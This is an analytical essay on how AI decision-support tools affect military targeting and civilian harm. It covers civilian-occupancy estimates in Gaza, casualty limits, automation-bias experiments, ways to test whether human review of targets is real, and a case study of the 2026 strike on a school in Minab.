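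An estimate also depends on correctly identifying the target. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), by the American research organisation CNA, draws on several thousand incidents and divides civilian harm into collateral damage and misidentification. If planners mistake a family for fighters, they will count only the neighbours as civilians at risk. If one man in ten on Lavender's list was there by mistake, as the reported sample implied, the estimates would have left those men out too.

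*The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* separates deaths that a commander expected and judged acceptable from deaths of people nobody had noticed. A reviewer can use this distinction to decide what to examine. If an attack killed 12 people, the reviewer should examine the commander's judgement if planners had expected 12 deaths, but should examine the intelligence first if they had expected none.

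### Where AI could help

Palantir has demonstrated software that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* The user chooses how large an area to search and which data to use, but the search always includes the global no-strike list. Because that list can be out of date, the company wants to add phone locations, recent photos and videos, and reports from aid workers. Staff rarely have time to read all this during a targeting cycle, but AI can pick out signs of civilians, including people passing through, for the user to confirm or reject.

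Palantir's software could fill some of the gaps in the American method of estimating civilian harm. Searching recent images might also reveal a playground at a site that an old database lists as a military base. But Palantir showed the software at a trade event, and buyers can't learn from a demonstration how many schools the software misses. People who have no phone signal and post no pictures may not appear in the data.

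When software finds no civilians in a building, that is weaker evidence of their absence than it may seem. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 buildings, 300 have civilians inside. The software detects civilians in 80% of those 300 and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other 700. It therefore finds no civilians in 690 buildings, but 60 of those do have civilians inside. That is about 9% of the buildings that appeared clear, much lower than the 30% for the whole list.

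AI could also help staff compare ways of attacking. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit, suggests using it to predict damage to essential infrastructure more accurately, taking local building materials into account. It could also show which less harmful options are available. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, then an American F-16 pilot, saw a convoy come under fire from buildings in an Afghan town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he held back because he feared for the people nearby and the fire didn't seem to be causing serious losses. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and dealt with the attackers. Software that showed where the gunship was could make it easier for a less experienced pilot to hold back.

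Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula likes these tools but doubts that they would apply in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day. He gives the example of a Chinese commander in a deep bunker with no civilians around him. An unnamed defence official told the magazine that fighting at speed puts civilians at much higher risk, and that jamming could cause weapons to hit them. I find the official more convincing, because Deptula also expects attacks on infrastructure, which civilians often live near or depend on.

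### Estimating who was still at home in Gaza

Israel's reported method in Gaza shows how an estimate can go wrong. According to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, the army divided the territory into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with prewar levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers assumed that people had left every building in a sector at the same rate. If half the sector seemed to have gone, they counted five people in a house that had ten residents before the war, typically without watching the house to check.

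The same phone data can fit very different situations. In one hypothetical example, phone use in a sector has fallen by half, and a house there had ten residents before the war.

| What happened | Estimate for the house | People actually inside |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each household left | 5 | 5 |
| Nobody left, but half the phones had no power or signal | 5 | 10 |
| Half the families left together, and this family stayed | 5 | 10 |
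| Half the people left, and the rest crowded into a quarter of the houses | 5 | 20 |

In the last two rows, the estimate is right for the sector as a whole, because other houses are empty. But planners who want to kill a man at home try to strike when he is there, so they mostly choose occupied houses. If his family stays or leaves with him, the estimate is too low every time he is at home, and the errors don't cancel out over many strikes.

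Old population data make estimates of civilian harm less accurate. According to Just Security, in May 2024 Human Rights Watch found Israeli data online, apparently from the system for monitoring evacuations, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. More than a quarter of Gaza's people had been born since that census. If officers used the same figures for individual buildings, a home listed with ten residents would have had about 13, ignoring deaths and moves.

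Just Security also points out that young children, elderly people and disabled people may not carry phones. Officers applied the remaining share to all prewar residents, with or without phones, so missing these people makes the estimate too low only if people without phones were less likely to leave. That seems likely for those who could not easily walk.

The army has not publicly explained why it considers the method lawful. Just Security expects it to argue that better information was often unavailable early in the war and that a rough estimate was preferable to none. That may be true of some strikes, but it is a weak defence of a general practice, because Gaza is small and was under drone surveillance day and night, so the army could often have observed the building. Just Security also cites media reports that American officers and people inside the Israeli military repeatedly warned senior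 officers that the method was inaccurate.

### The reported casualty limits

This kind of error is more dangerous when a force accepts more expected deaths. Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024) says the limit rose to 20 civilians per strike, from between zero and five. AAP's *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* adds that mid-ranking officers could approve such strikes, and that the army could now attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours. Under the phone method, a building with 40 prewar residents in a half-empty sector would be estimated to hold 20 people, which is within the limit, even if all 40 were still inside.

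The army also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk, according to ThePrint. With no such limit, a hundred strikes that each endanger 20 people can put 2,000 at risk in a day without any officer exceeding his authority. On a few occasions, the high command reportedly approved strikes that it knew would endanger about 100 civilians. It tightened the rules from November 2023.

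These three outlets were all summarising one New York Times investigation, so they don't independently confirm each other. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a separate Washington Post investigation, which found that the accepted number of civilian deaths per Hamas operative rose from one to 15. Both newspapers report that the army accepted much more civilian harm, though their numbers differ. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* mentions the monitoring group's own count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. That count shows that very deadly strikes were common, but not how many deaths the planners expected.

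The Israeli army told the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used means and methods that "adhere to the rules of law", according to JTA. It also said that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, describes Israeli procedures for confirming that a target is military and minimising collateral damage. The law sets no maximum number of civilian deaths, so a higher limit is not unlawful in itself.

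### Comparing lives with military advantage

JTA describes an Israeli strike that killed a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. A lawyer judging whether the attack was proportionate would have to ask how many deaths the officers expected and how much the commander's death would weaken his organisation. Even with both answers, the lawyer would have to weigh lives against a military advantage without a common unit for measuring them.

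The ICRC's commentary on the First Additional Protocol allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and relies on their common sense and good faith. Reasonable commanders with the same information may disagree, but no reasonable person could accept an attack such as destroying a full apartment block to kill one sentry.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI decision support may reduce this judgement to a calculation. She sees the software as the next step in a long trend of armies turning legal and ethical questions into numbers. During the Vietnam War, American officials used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The scores looked objective but depended on subjective reports, and some people manipulated the data. Critics use the term "McNamara fallacy", after the defence secretary Robert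 McNamara, for the wider mistake of concentrating on what can be counted and treating the rest as if it did not matter.

Planners in the same period began to estimate collateral damage, at first mainly to infrastructure and later to people. After 2001 American forces combined these estimates with casualty cut-off values. An officer had to ask a superior for approval if the expected number of civilian deaths was above the cut-off. The cut-off was never meant to separate lawful attacks from unlawful ones. But an officer who sees an estimate of 12 and a cut-off of 20 may feel that the strike is clearly acceptable, and may not ask whether waiting until a family goes out in the morning would spare them. The law requires officers to look for such ways of avoiding harm, however few deaths they expect.

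*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* likewise argues that AI makes the law of targeting more mechanical. I think the argument is strongest against formulas meant to give the final answer. Any such formula needs a weight for military advantage, and whoever sets that weight makes the most important judgement, perhaps months before the attack and without knowing who will be in the building. A human still makes this judgement, but the commander may no longer feel responsible for it.

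The historical examples show that armies have misused figures, but they don't show that commanders would protect civilians better without them. A commander who has no estimate may guess, and a guess is harder to challenge later. Dorsey herself accepts that AI tools can sometimes help protect civilians.

### What figures can do

Some human rights advocates have also defended the limits. Sarah Holewinski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, told Defense Daily that a cut-off value is a "forcing mechanism" that makes officers discuss, before a campaign begins, what civilian harm they would accept. She had earlier advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights. The United States had dropped cut-off values from its doctrine by 2018.

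Investigators can compare an estimate of four civilian deaths with what happened, because it is a prediction. A limit of 20 deaths is a policy, so evidence about past strikes cannot prove it right or wrong. A limit can still be useful if it is low and sends difficult cases to a more senior officer who examines them properly, but it does harm if officers treat it as the number of deaths they are allowed to cause.

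Predictions of civilian harm improve only if someone checks them against what happened. If planners expected 100 civilian deaths over 200 strikes and investigators later found 180, they would know their estimates were much too low. They should also compare the figures by type of building, since a method that works well for warehouses can work badly for apartment blocks. Defense Daily quotes an argument that this kind of review would let planners correct estimates that were too low and give commanders more freedom where estimates had been too high.

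Statistical estimates are sometimes more accurate than traditional intelligence. According to Just Security, Allied mathematicians in the Second World War used serial numbers from captured and damaged German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. Intelligence reports had put it at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. The serial numbers were closely tied to the number of tanks built, whereas a silent phone in Gaza could mean that its owner had left, had no electricity or was dead.

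The Israeli army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike, so its officers could not tell how accurate the phone method was. The case for using numerical estimates therefore does little to justify how the army used them. A force that relies on such estimates for thousands of strikes should at least investigate a random sample of those strikes.

### Whether the law could require AI

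If AI can reduce civilian harm, an army that has it but doesn't use it may be failing to take a feasible precaution. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites the view that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians includes trying to use new technology, such as AI, to give attack planners more information.

Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a National Guard artillery officer, takes a narrower position in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). She writes that the law does not require any particular technology. But if an army gives its officers a system that reduces uncertainty and they do not learn to use it, they may fail to assess the available information in good faith. Officers can still reject the system's recommendations, and she wants units to check regularly that its data are current. She expects less of a crew returning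 fire than of a headquarters with time to plan.

Her argument concerns attacks on enemy artillery, which is a military target by its nature. It would be harder to apply to a suspected fighter at home, because his identity and the number of people around him may be uncertain. She also relies mostly on what the systems are designed to do, but justifying a duty to use them would require evidence of how they perform in practice.

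The most important evidence would be a comparison of the same staff's work with and without the software. Testers could give the software to one of two teams, have both assess the same buildings in the same amount of time, with occupants known only to the testers, and count the civilians each team missed. Neither Palantir's demonstration nor the Air Force's planning trials made this comparison. The tool would also have to work where the force is fighting, with recent enough data, and officers would need access to it before the attack.

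Evidence that software does one task well would not show that it does another well. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) examines separate stages in the use of such software, including classifying people and locating them. Good evidence that software can spot schools might support a duty to use it for that purpose, but not a duty to let it name suspected fighters.

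The software would also have to improve on simpler precautions or add to them. If a drone can watch a house for ten minutes, a statistical estimate is a poor substitute. After a 2002 Israeli strike on a Hamas leader also killed 14 bystanders, an Israeli government commission stressed the need for positive intelligence about civilians near a target. It concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had put enough resources into examining the expected harm.

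Governments have not agreed on how these duties apply. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* still called for talks on applying precautions in attack to military AI, and for common practices on testing and on reviews after attacks.

I think the case for a duty is strongest when the software can only add a warning. If staff do all their usual checks and then run a search that may reveal a clinic they missed, the main drawbacks are the time it takes and some false alarms. The case is much weaker if they skip a check because the software found nothing. In the earlier example, 60 of the 690 buildings the software marked as empty of civilians had civilians inside, and a person watching live video might have seen some of them.

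## Testing whether human review is real

A reviewer can catch what software misses only by looking at the evidence and being willing to disagree. A signed approval doesn't show whether the reviewer would have noticed a mistake, so somebody has to test the reviewers as well as the software.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, produces errors of commission and errors of omission. For example, an officer may approve a strike on a bus because software has labelled it a troop carrier, or an analyst may never look at a clinic because the software did not mark it.

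Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which people reject correct advice from a machine. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical can therefore replace one kind of mistake with another. An air-defence crew may let a missile hit a barracks if it ignores a correct warning, or shoot down an airliner if it ignores a correct "civilian" label.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how each shootdown happened. He is a psychologist who led the Army's later efforts to keep Patriot operators vigilant.

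The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a "second look" before any further launch, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the rest of the system in automatic mode. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that the crews prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found the F-18 instead.

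The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned in training to trust the software. That trust was partly justified, because Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriots wrongly shot down two of the aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. Because real missiles were so rare, those two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

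Too much trust was only one cause. The board also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly and that batteries had weak connections to the rest of the air defences.

An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. After the 1991 war with Iraq, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience, despite his warning of the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even with a "warm body" at the controls. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if staff are following procedure when they trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than with one operator's bias.

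After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get permission. No more missiles came, but if one had, the new rule could have led to deaths by relying too little on the machine.

### The USS Vincennes

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

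Their account is a single sentence, and not everyone blames the crew. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) cites both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns as accidents caused partly by flaws in software development and procurement. The two explanations are compatible, because a computer can hold the right answer while its screens make it hard to find. A crew that never took in the answer did not exactly reject it, so an investigator has to establish both what the computer had stored and what the crew saw.

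Ding also describes a 2017 collision between another American warship, the USS John McCain, and an oil tanker that killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

### The West Point experiment

These accidents show that both kinds of mistake can kill, but not how common either is. Kahn and colleagues ran what they call the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army academy for future officers, completed a roughly 12-minute survey. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians from a 2022 survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university.

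Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. The main results cover only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

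| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Participant followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Participant rejected correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted share following the advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all trials, including those in which that mistake was impossible. For example, people couldn't follow wrong advice when the advice was right. If 50 of every 100 trials had wrong advice and civilians followed it in nine, they followed it 18% of the time. The last row gives the researchers' estimates for trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. These estimates are more useful to a commander who wants to know what happens when the software is wrong.

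The figures for rejected advice need more caution. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch to it. But the number of trials in this count matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. If half of the advice was correct, participants would have "rejected" about 90% of the correct advice, which is hard to explain otherwise. The similar percentages therefore don't show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to AI.

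The same way of counting may understate the harm from wrong advice, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. During practice, civilians were right 52% of the time and cadets 77%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice changed roughly 35% of the civilians' right answers and 11% of the cadets'. These rough estimates suggest that the cadets' advantage may be even larger than published.

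The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They scored about twice as high on knowledge of AI, but in the researchers' statistical model, being a West Point cadet predicted who followed wrong advice, while knowledge of and experience with AI did not. Military training or the kind of student West Point admits could explain this.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they said it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-founded confidence, but the "extensively tested" adviser in the experiment was no more likely to be right, so the cadets were trusting a label. A supplier's assurance could have the same effect on a real reviewer.

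The experiment has other limits:

- Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they were students, not experienced officers.
- They made only 20 of the errors that matter most here.
- The task was simple, and nobody had been awake all night or had a commander waiting for an answer.
- The civilians answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used tools such as ChatGPT.
- The researchers did not test errors of omission, so the results don't show whether cadets would notice a threat when the software gave no alert.

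### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The 702 civilians came from this group.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people in the middle group know enough to feel confident about AI but too little to recognise its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make a reviewer trust AI more, although the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

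Changing an answer is right when the advice is correct, so more switching does not always mean more bias. The results are weakest for the most knowledgeable people, because only 25 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly.

Another result bears more directly on training. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly in practice and counted how many of their changes corrected a mistake and how many introduced one. About half of the changes were corrections among those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

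### Simulated decisions to kill

People relied on a machine much more when they had no way to check its answer. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone-warfare game in which participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

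The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's introduction included a warning that it was fallible. Yet when the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67.3% in the second, with 423. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3%, worse than chance, in the second. A humanlike appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants still reversed their identification 65% of the time when the disagreement came from a plain machine that gave its answers in a text box.

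These percentages are not directly comparable with the 18.2% from the aircraft task. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed, whereas the aircraft figure also includes people whose first answer was already wrong. The tasks also differ in an important way, because people could compare the wings and tail with a guide in the easier aircraft rounds but had only their memory in the drone game. An analyst with fresh video is more like the people in those aircraft rounds, while an analyst with a blurred image and a confidence score is more like the drone players. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble military procedures and that future studies should use people with relevant expertise.

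Reviewers are sometimes told to form their own view before seeing the software's answer. Participants in all these experiments answered first, and many still abandoned their answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment, but the task was planning healthy meals, so a military buyer would need to test them again.

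None of these experiments had more than 12 main rounds, while a military reviewer may see thousands of suggestions. GZERO Media does not report how many suggestions were wrong, so the once sceptical American targeter who ended up repeatedly clicking "accept" may have been accepting good ones. But his change of attitude fits earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

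Better software can therefore lead to worse review. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 suggestions and wary reviewers catch 80 of them, leaving 20. An update cuts the mistakes to 30, but the reviewers now trust the system and catch only 6. That leaves 24 mistakes, four more than before.

### Reasons that software may miss

A reviewer can also have a good reason to stop an attack even when the software has identified the target correctly. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, use the example of the "naked soldier", an enemy combatant who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The law may permit an attack, but a person who sees him may doubt that it is right. They argue that developers cannot train a system on every such circumstance. An experienced person can notice that something matters without looking for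 it or relying on a rule.

They assert that AI cannot make such judgements but don't prove it, and human intuition is not always humane or accurate. If the crew of the Vincennes did override a correct identification, they were using their own judgement too. The argument supports letting people stop attacks better than it supports letting them approve attacks against the evidence. Even then, refusing to fire at an incoming missile can get people killed.

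This kind of judgement also depends on what the reviewer can see. Someone who looks at live video may notice that a man is washing or that a child has walked up to him. If the screen shows only a map symbol and a score of 92, the reviewer has no such details to judge from experience.

Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and too many decisions use up. They suggest that a commander may responsibly hand some work to an AI system that nobody fully understands if she would otherwise use up the judgement she needs for more important decisions. She should first try giving the work to simpler, predictable software or to other people. On this view, a headquarters may improve human review of targets by using AI to sort routine reports, but makes that review worse if it uses AI to send each tired reviewer more targets.

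People may be warier of machines on moral questions than on factual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But these are self-reports, and people don't always notice when advice has influenced them. A reviewer who rejects a machine's moral advice could still accept its identification of the man in the picture as a fighter, and that may settle the decision.

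### Signs of a real review

The ICRC warns that a reviewer can become a "rubber stamp", especially when one system combines many steps into a single output that a person can only approve or reject. Several signs can help an investigator tell whether this has happened, but each can mislead.

Review time is the easiest thing to measure. If a log shows that nobody had long enough to open the evidence, the review wasn't real. A long review proves much less, because the reviewer may have been waiting for a phone call. A quick review can still be real, since an expert can sometimes recognise a launcher in seconds. Comparing review times across targets is more informative. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on every target, however clear or confusing, probably isn't examining them.

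An investigator should also find out what evidence the reviewer had apart from the software's output. ICRC guidance calls for systems that let users cross-check an output against another source. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) adds a test of whether operators can explain why the AI recommended a target and know what it cannot distinguish, such as a weapon from a shovel. Reviewers must know the software's weaknesses, but they can repeat its explanation without checking it, and a reviewer who sees a rocket launcher in fresh video can confirm the target without knowing why the software flagged it.

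Reviewers may repeat an AI's errors even when they work from separate evidence. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. An analyst who has used the same targeting software for a year may likewise have learned to make its mistakes. A force could check for this by giving a sample of cases to analysts who have never used the software and comparing their judgements.

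The reviewer also needs the power to refuse. Under a proposal in Small Wars Journal, an operator could dismiss any recommendation on a "gut feeling", even one with high statistical confidence. An investigator should ask who can overrule a refusal and what happened to the last person who refused. Testers should try to stop simulated attacks at each stage, because Patriot commanders in 2003 thought they had added a second look but did not get one. Even a reviewer who can refuse may never do so, because nothing looks wrong or because superiors praise high strike totals.

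Rejection rates show whether reviewers use their power to reject suggestions, but not whether they use it well. In this invented example, software makes 1,000 suggestions, and 100 are wrong.

| | Careful reviewers | Reviewers who reject at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 90 | 10 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 10 | 90 |
| Overall rejection rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong suggestions approved | 10 | 90 |

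A very low rejection rate can expose poor review. If an audit shows that 10% of the AI's suggestions were wrong but reviewers rejected only 2%, they must have approved at least 80% of the wrong ones. But reviewers who know someone is watching the rate can raise it by rejecting a few weak suggestions each day.

Testers can directly measure whether reviewers catch mistakes by inserting suggestions they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers approve. Airports test screeners in a similar way by adding images of weapons to luggage scans. Military testers should use exercises or recordings of past cases, so that no planted target can reach a weapon. The tests should also include correct suggestions that look odd, to detect algorithm aversion, and real threats or clinics that the software leaves unmarked, to detect errors of omission.

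If reviewers catch all 30 planted errors in a fair test, testers can be 95% confident that the reviewers miss less than about 10% of errors of that kind. The result may not hold for tired staff in a real war, and people who know they are taking a test usually try harder. Testers can plant only the errors they think of. To reproduce the error behind the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, they would have to put the same outdated address in every database the reviewers consult.

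## Following one failed strike through every check

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in the country's south. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school had gone through the usual American procedure for approving targets, and at least seven checks could have stopped the attack.

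The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which carries a Bloomberg investigation from September. Its main sources took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, asked not to be named and said they could share only some of what they knew. Almost everything known about decisions inside the American military comes from unnamed sources, though anyone can check the satellite images and the archived copies of the school's website.

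### The attack and the death toll

American and Israeli strikes across Iran began at 9.45 local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). A resident, citing four other people, told Amnesty that staff had started asking parents at about 10 o'clock to collect their children. If he is right, staff had about 45 minutes before the strike, and many children were still waiting when it hit.

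Israel's military told Human Rights Watch (2026) that it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

Death tolls range from 156 to more than 175. The other figures below come from Reuters (2026), UN News (2026), the UN human rights office OHCHR (2026), DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) and Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

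| Who gave the figure | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials in Geneva, March (Reuters) | No figure | 168 |
| Chair of the UN fact-finding mission, March (UN News) | More than 168 | No figure |
| Minab's prosecutor, April (DeCamp) | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian officials, cited in July (Stewart and Ali) | More than 175 | No figure |
| UN human rights experts, July (OHCHR) | At least 168 | No figure |
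| Independent investigators, cited in September (Shalev) | 157 | 123 |

The number 168 appears both as a count of children killed and as a count of everyone killed, so at least one of those reports is probably wrong. The prosecutor gave the most detailed count, listing 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. He works for a government at war with the United States, but the independent count differs from his by only one. The true total is probably close to 156 or 157.

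According to the prosecutor's list, 73 of the pupils killed were boys and 47 were girls. The girls and the teachers, who were all women, made up just under half of the dead. These figures contradict the many reports that call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, and the UN experts' statement in July that almost all the dead were women and girls.

### How a school stayed on a target list

American analysts had recorded the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years earlier, and they may have been right at the time. The building was part of the Guard's compound until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016, Military Times reports, citing Amnesty's analysis of satellite images. An expiry date on the listing would have worked better than rereading the old evidence, which was probably sound when the analysts used it and so would not have exposed the mistake. If each listing had lapsed after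 two years unless someone looked at a new image, this one would have lapsed long before the war.

By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, which make the building's use fairly easy to identify. The school also had a website and used social media. Albergotti (2026), citing Reuters in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Iranian business listings included it too. Comparing new and old images should have caught the error, as should a search for schools to put on the no-strike list.

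Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The note should have gone to whoever was responsible for the listing, and that person should have been required to answer it. In Belgrade in 1999, the officer who doubted the target at least telephoned his colleagues. If the account of the 2019 note is accurate, more observant analysts would not have helped at this point, because the military already had the information.

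There may also have been more recent warnings. Military Times relays a CNN report, from sources briefed on preliminary findings, that Central Command derived the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes a later CNN report, in which unnamed officials said that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran. The commanders reportedly did so for "expediency", and the officials said that this led directly to the strike. To act on such a warning, a headquarters can bar a target from the strike list until a named officer has looked at a recent image.

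### From the list to the launch

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. Officials from the inquiry told Bloomberg that this order left less time to settle the target list. The Guard's naval branch was a high priority for Central Command. Staff entered the Minab site in Maven with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had needed hours to prepare such lists in earlier conflicts, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

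Former military leaders told Albergotti that reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. It's unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab.

Analysts could have rechecked every target if recent images were available. At ten minutes each, the roughly 1,000 targets hit on the first day would have taken about 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for 20 analysts. The school was a fixed site, so the only time pressure came from the planned start of the attack.

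The inquiry officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials did not know why. This is a clear example of an error of omission. A written list of the checks Maven did not perform might have prevented the misunderstanding, as might an exercise in which testers planted an outdated record to see who found it. Former senior officers work for Palantir at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, but nobody has reported whether the staff ever asked them what Maven checked.

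A civilian-harm specialist might still have found the school. These specialists map where civilians live and work around a target, estimate how many are present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration had built up their teams after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of those teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. Military Times, citing Politico, dates the cuts to February 2026, the month of the strike.

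None of the specialists reviewed the Minab site. The inquiry officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the specialists in planning. Their review was never mandatory, although it had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. It probably would have, since looking for schools is part of the job and this school had a website, but one person would have struggled with the number of targets. Working ten hours a day for two weeks, one person would have had about 8 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, compared with 84 minutes for a team of ten.

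Other reviewers had little chance of catching the error if they relied on the same record. Military lawyers examine the target list, but a lawyer who reads "Revolutionary Guard facility" has no obvious reason to object. Planners who estimate civilian harm count the people around a military target, but the pupils were inside the area recorded as the target, so the estimate could have missed them.

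The last opportunity came on the morning of the strike, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. If staff did start calling parents at 10 o'clock, anyone watching live video of the site might have seen families arriving before the missiles hit.

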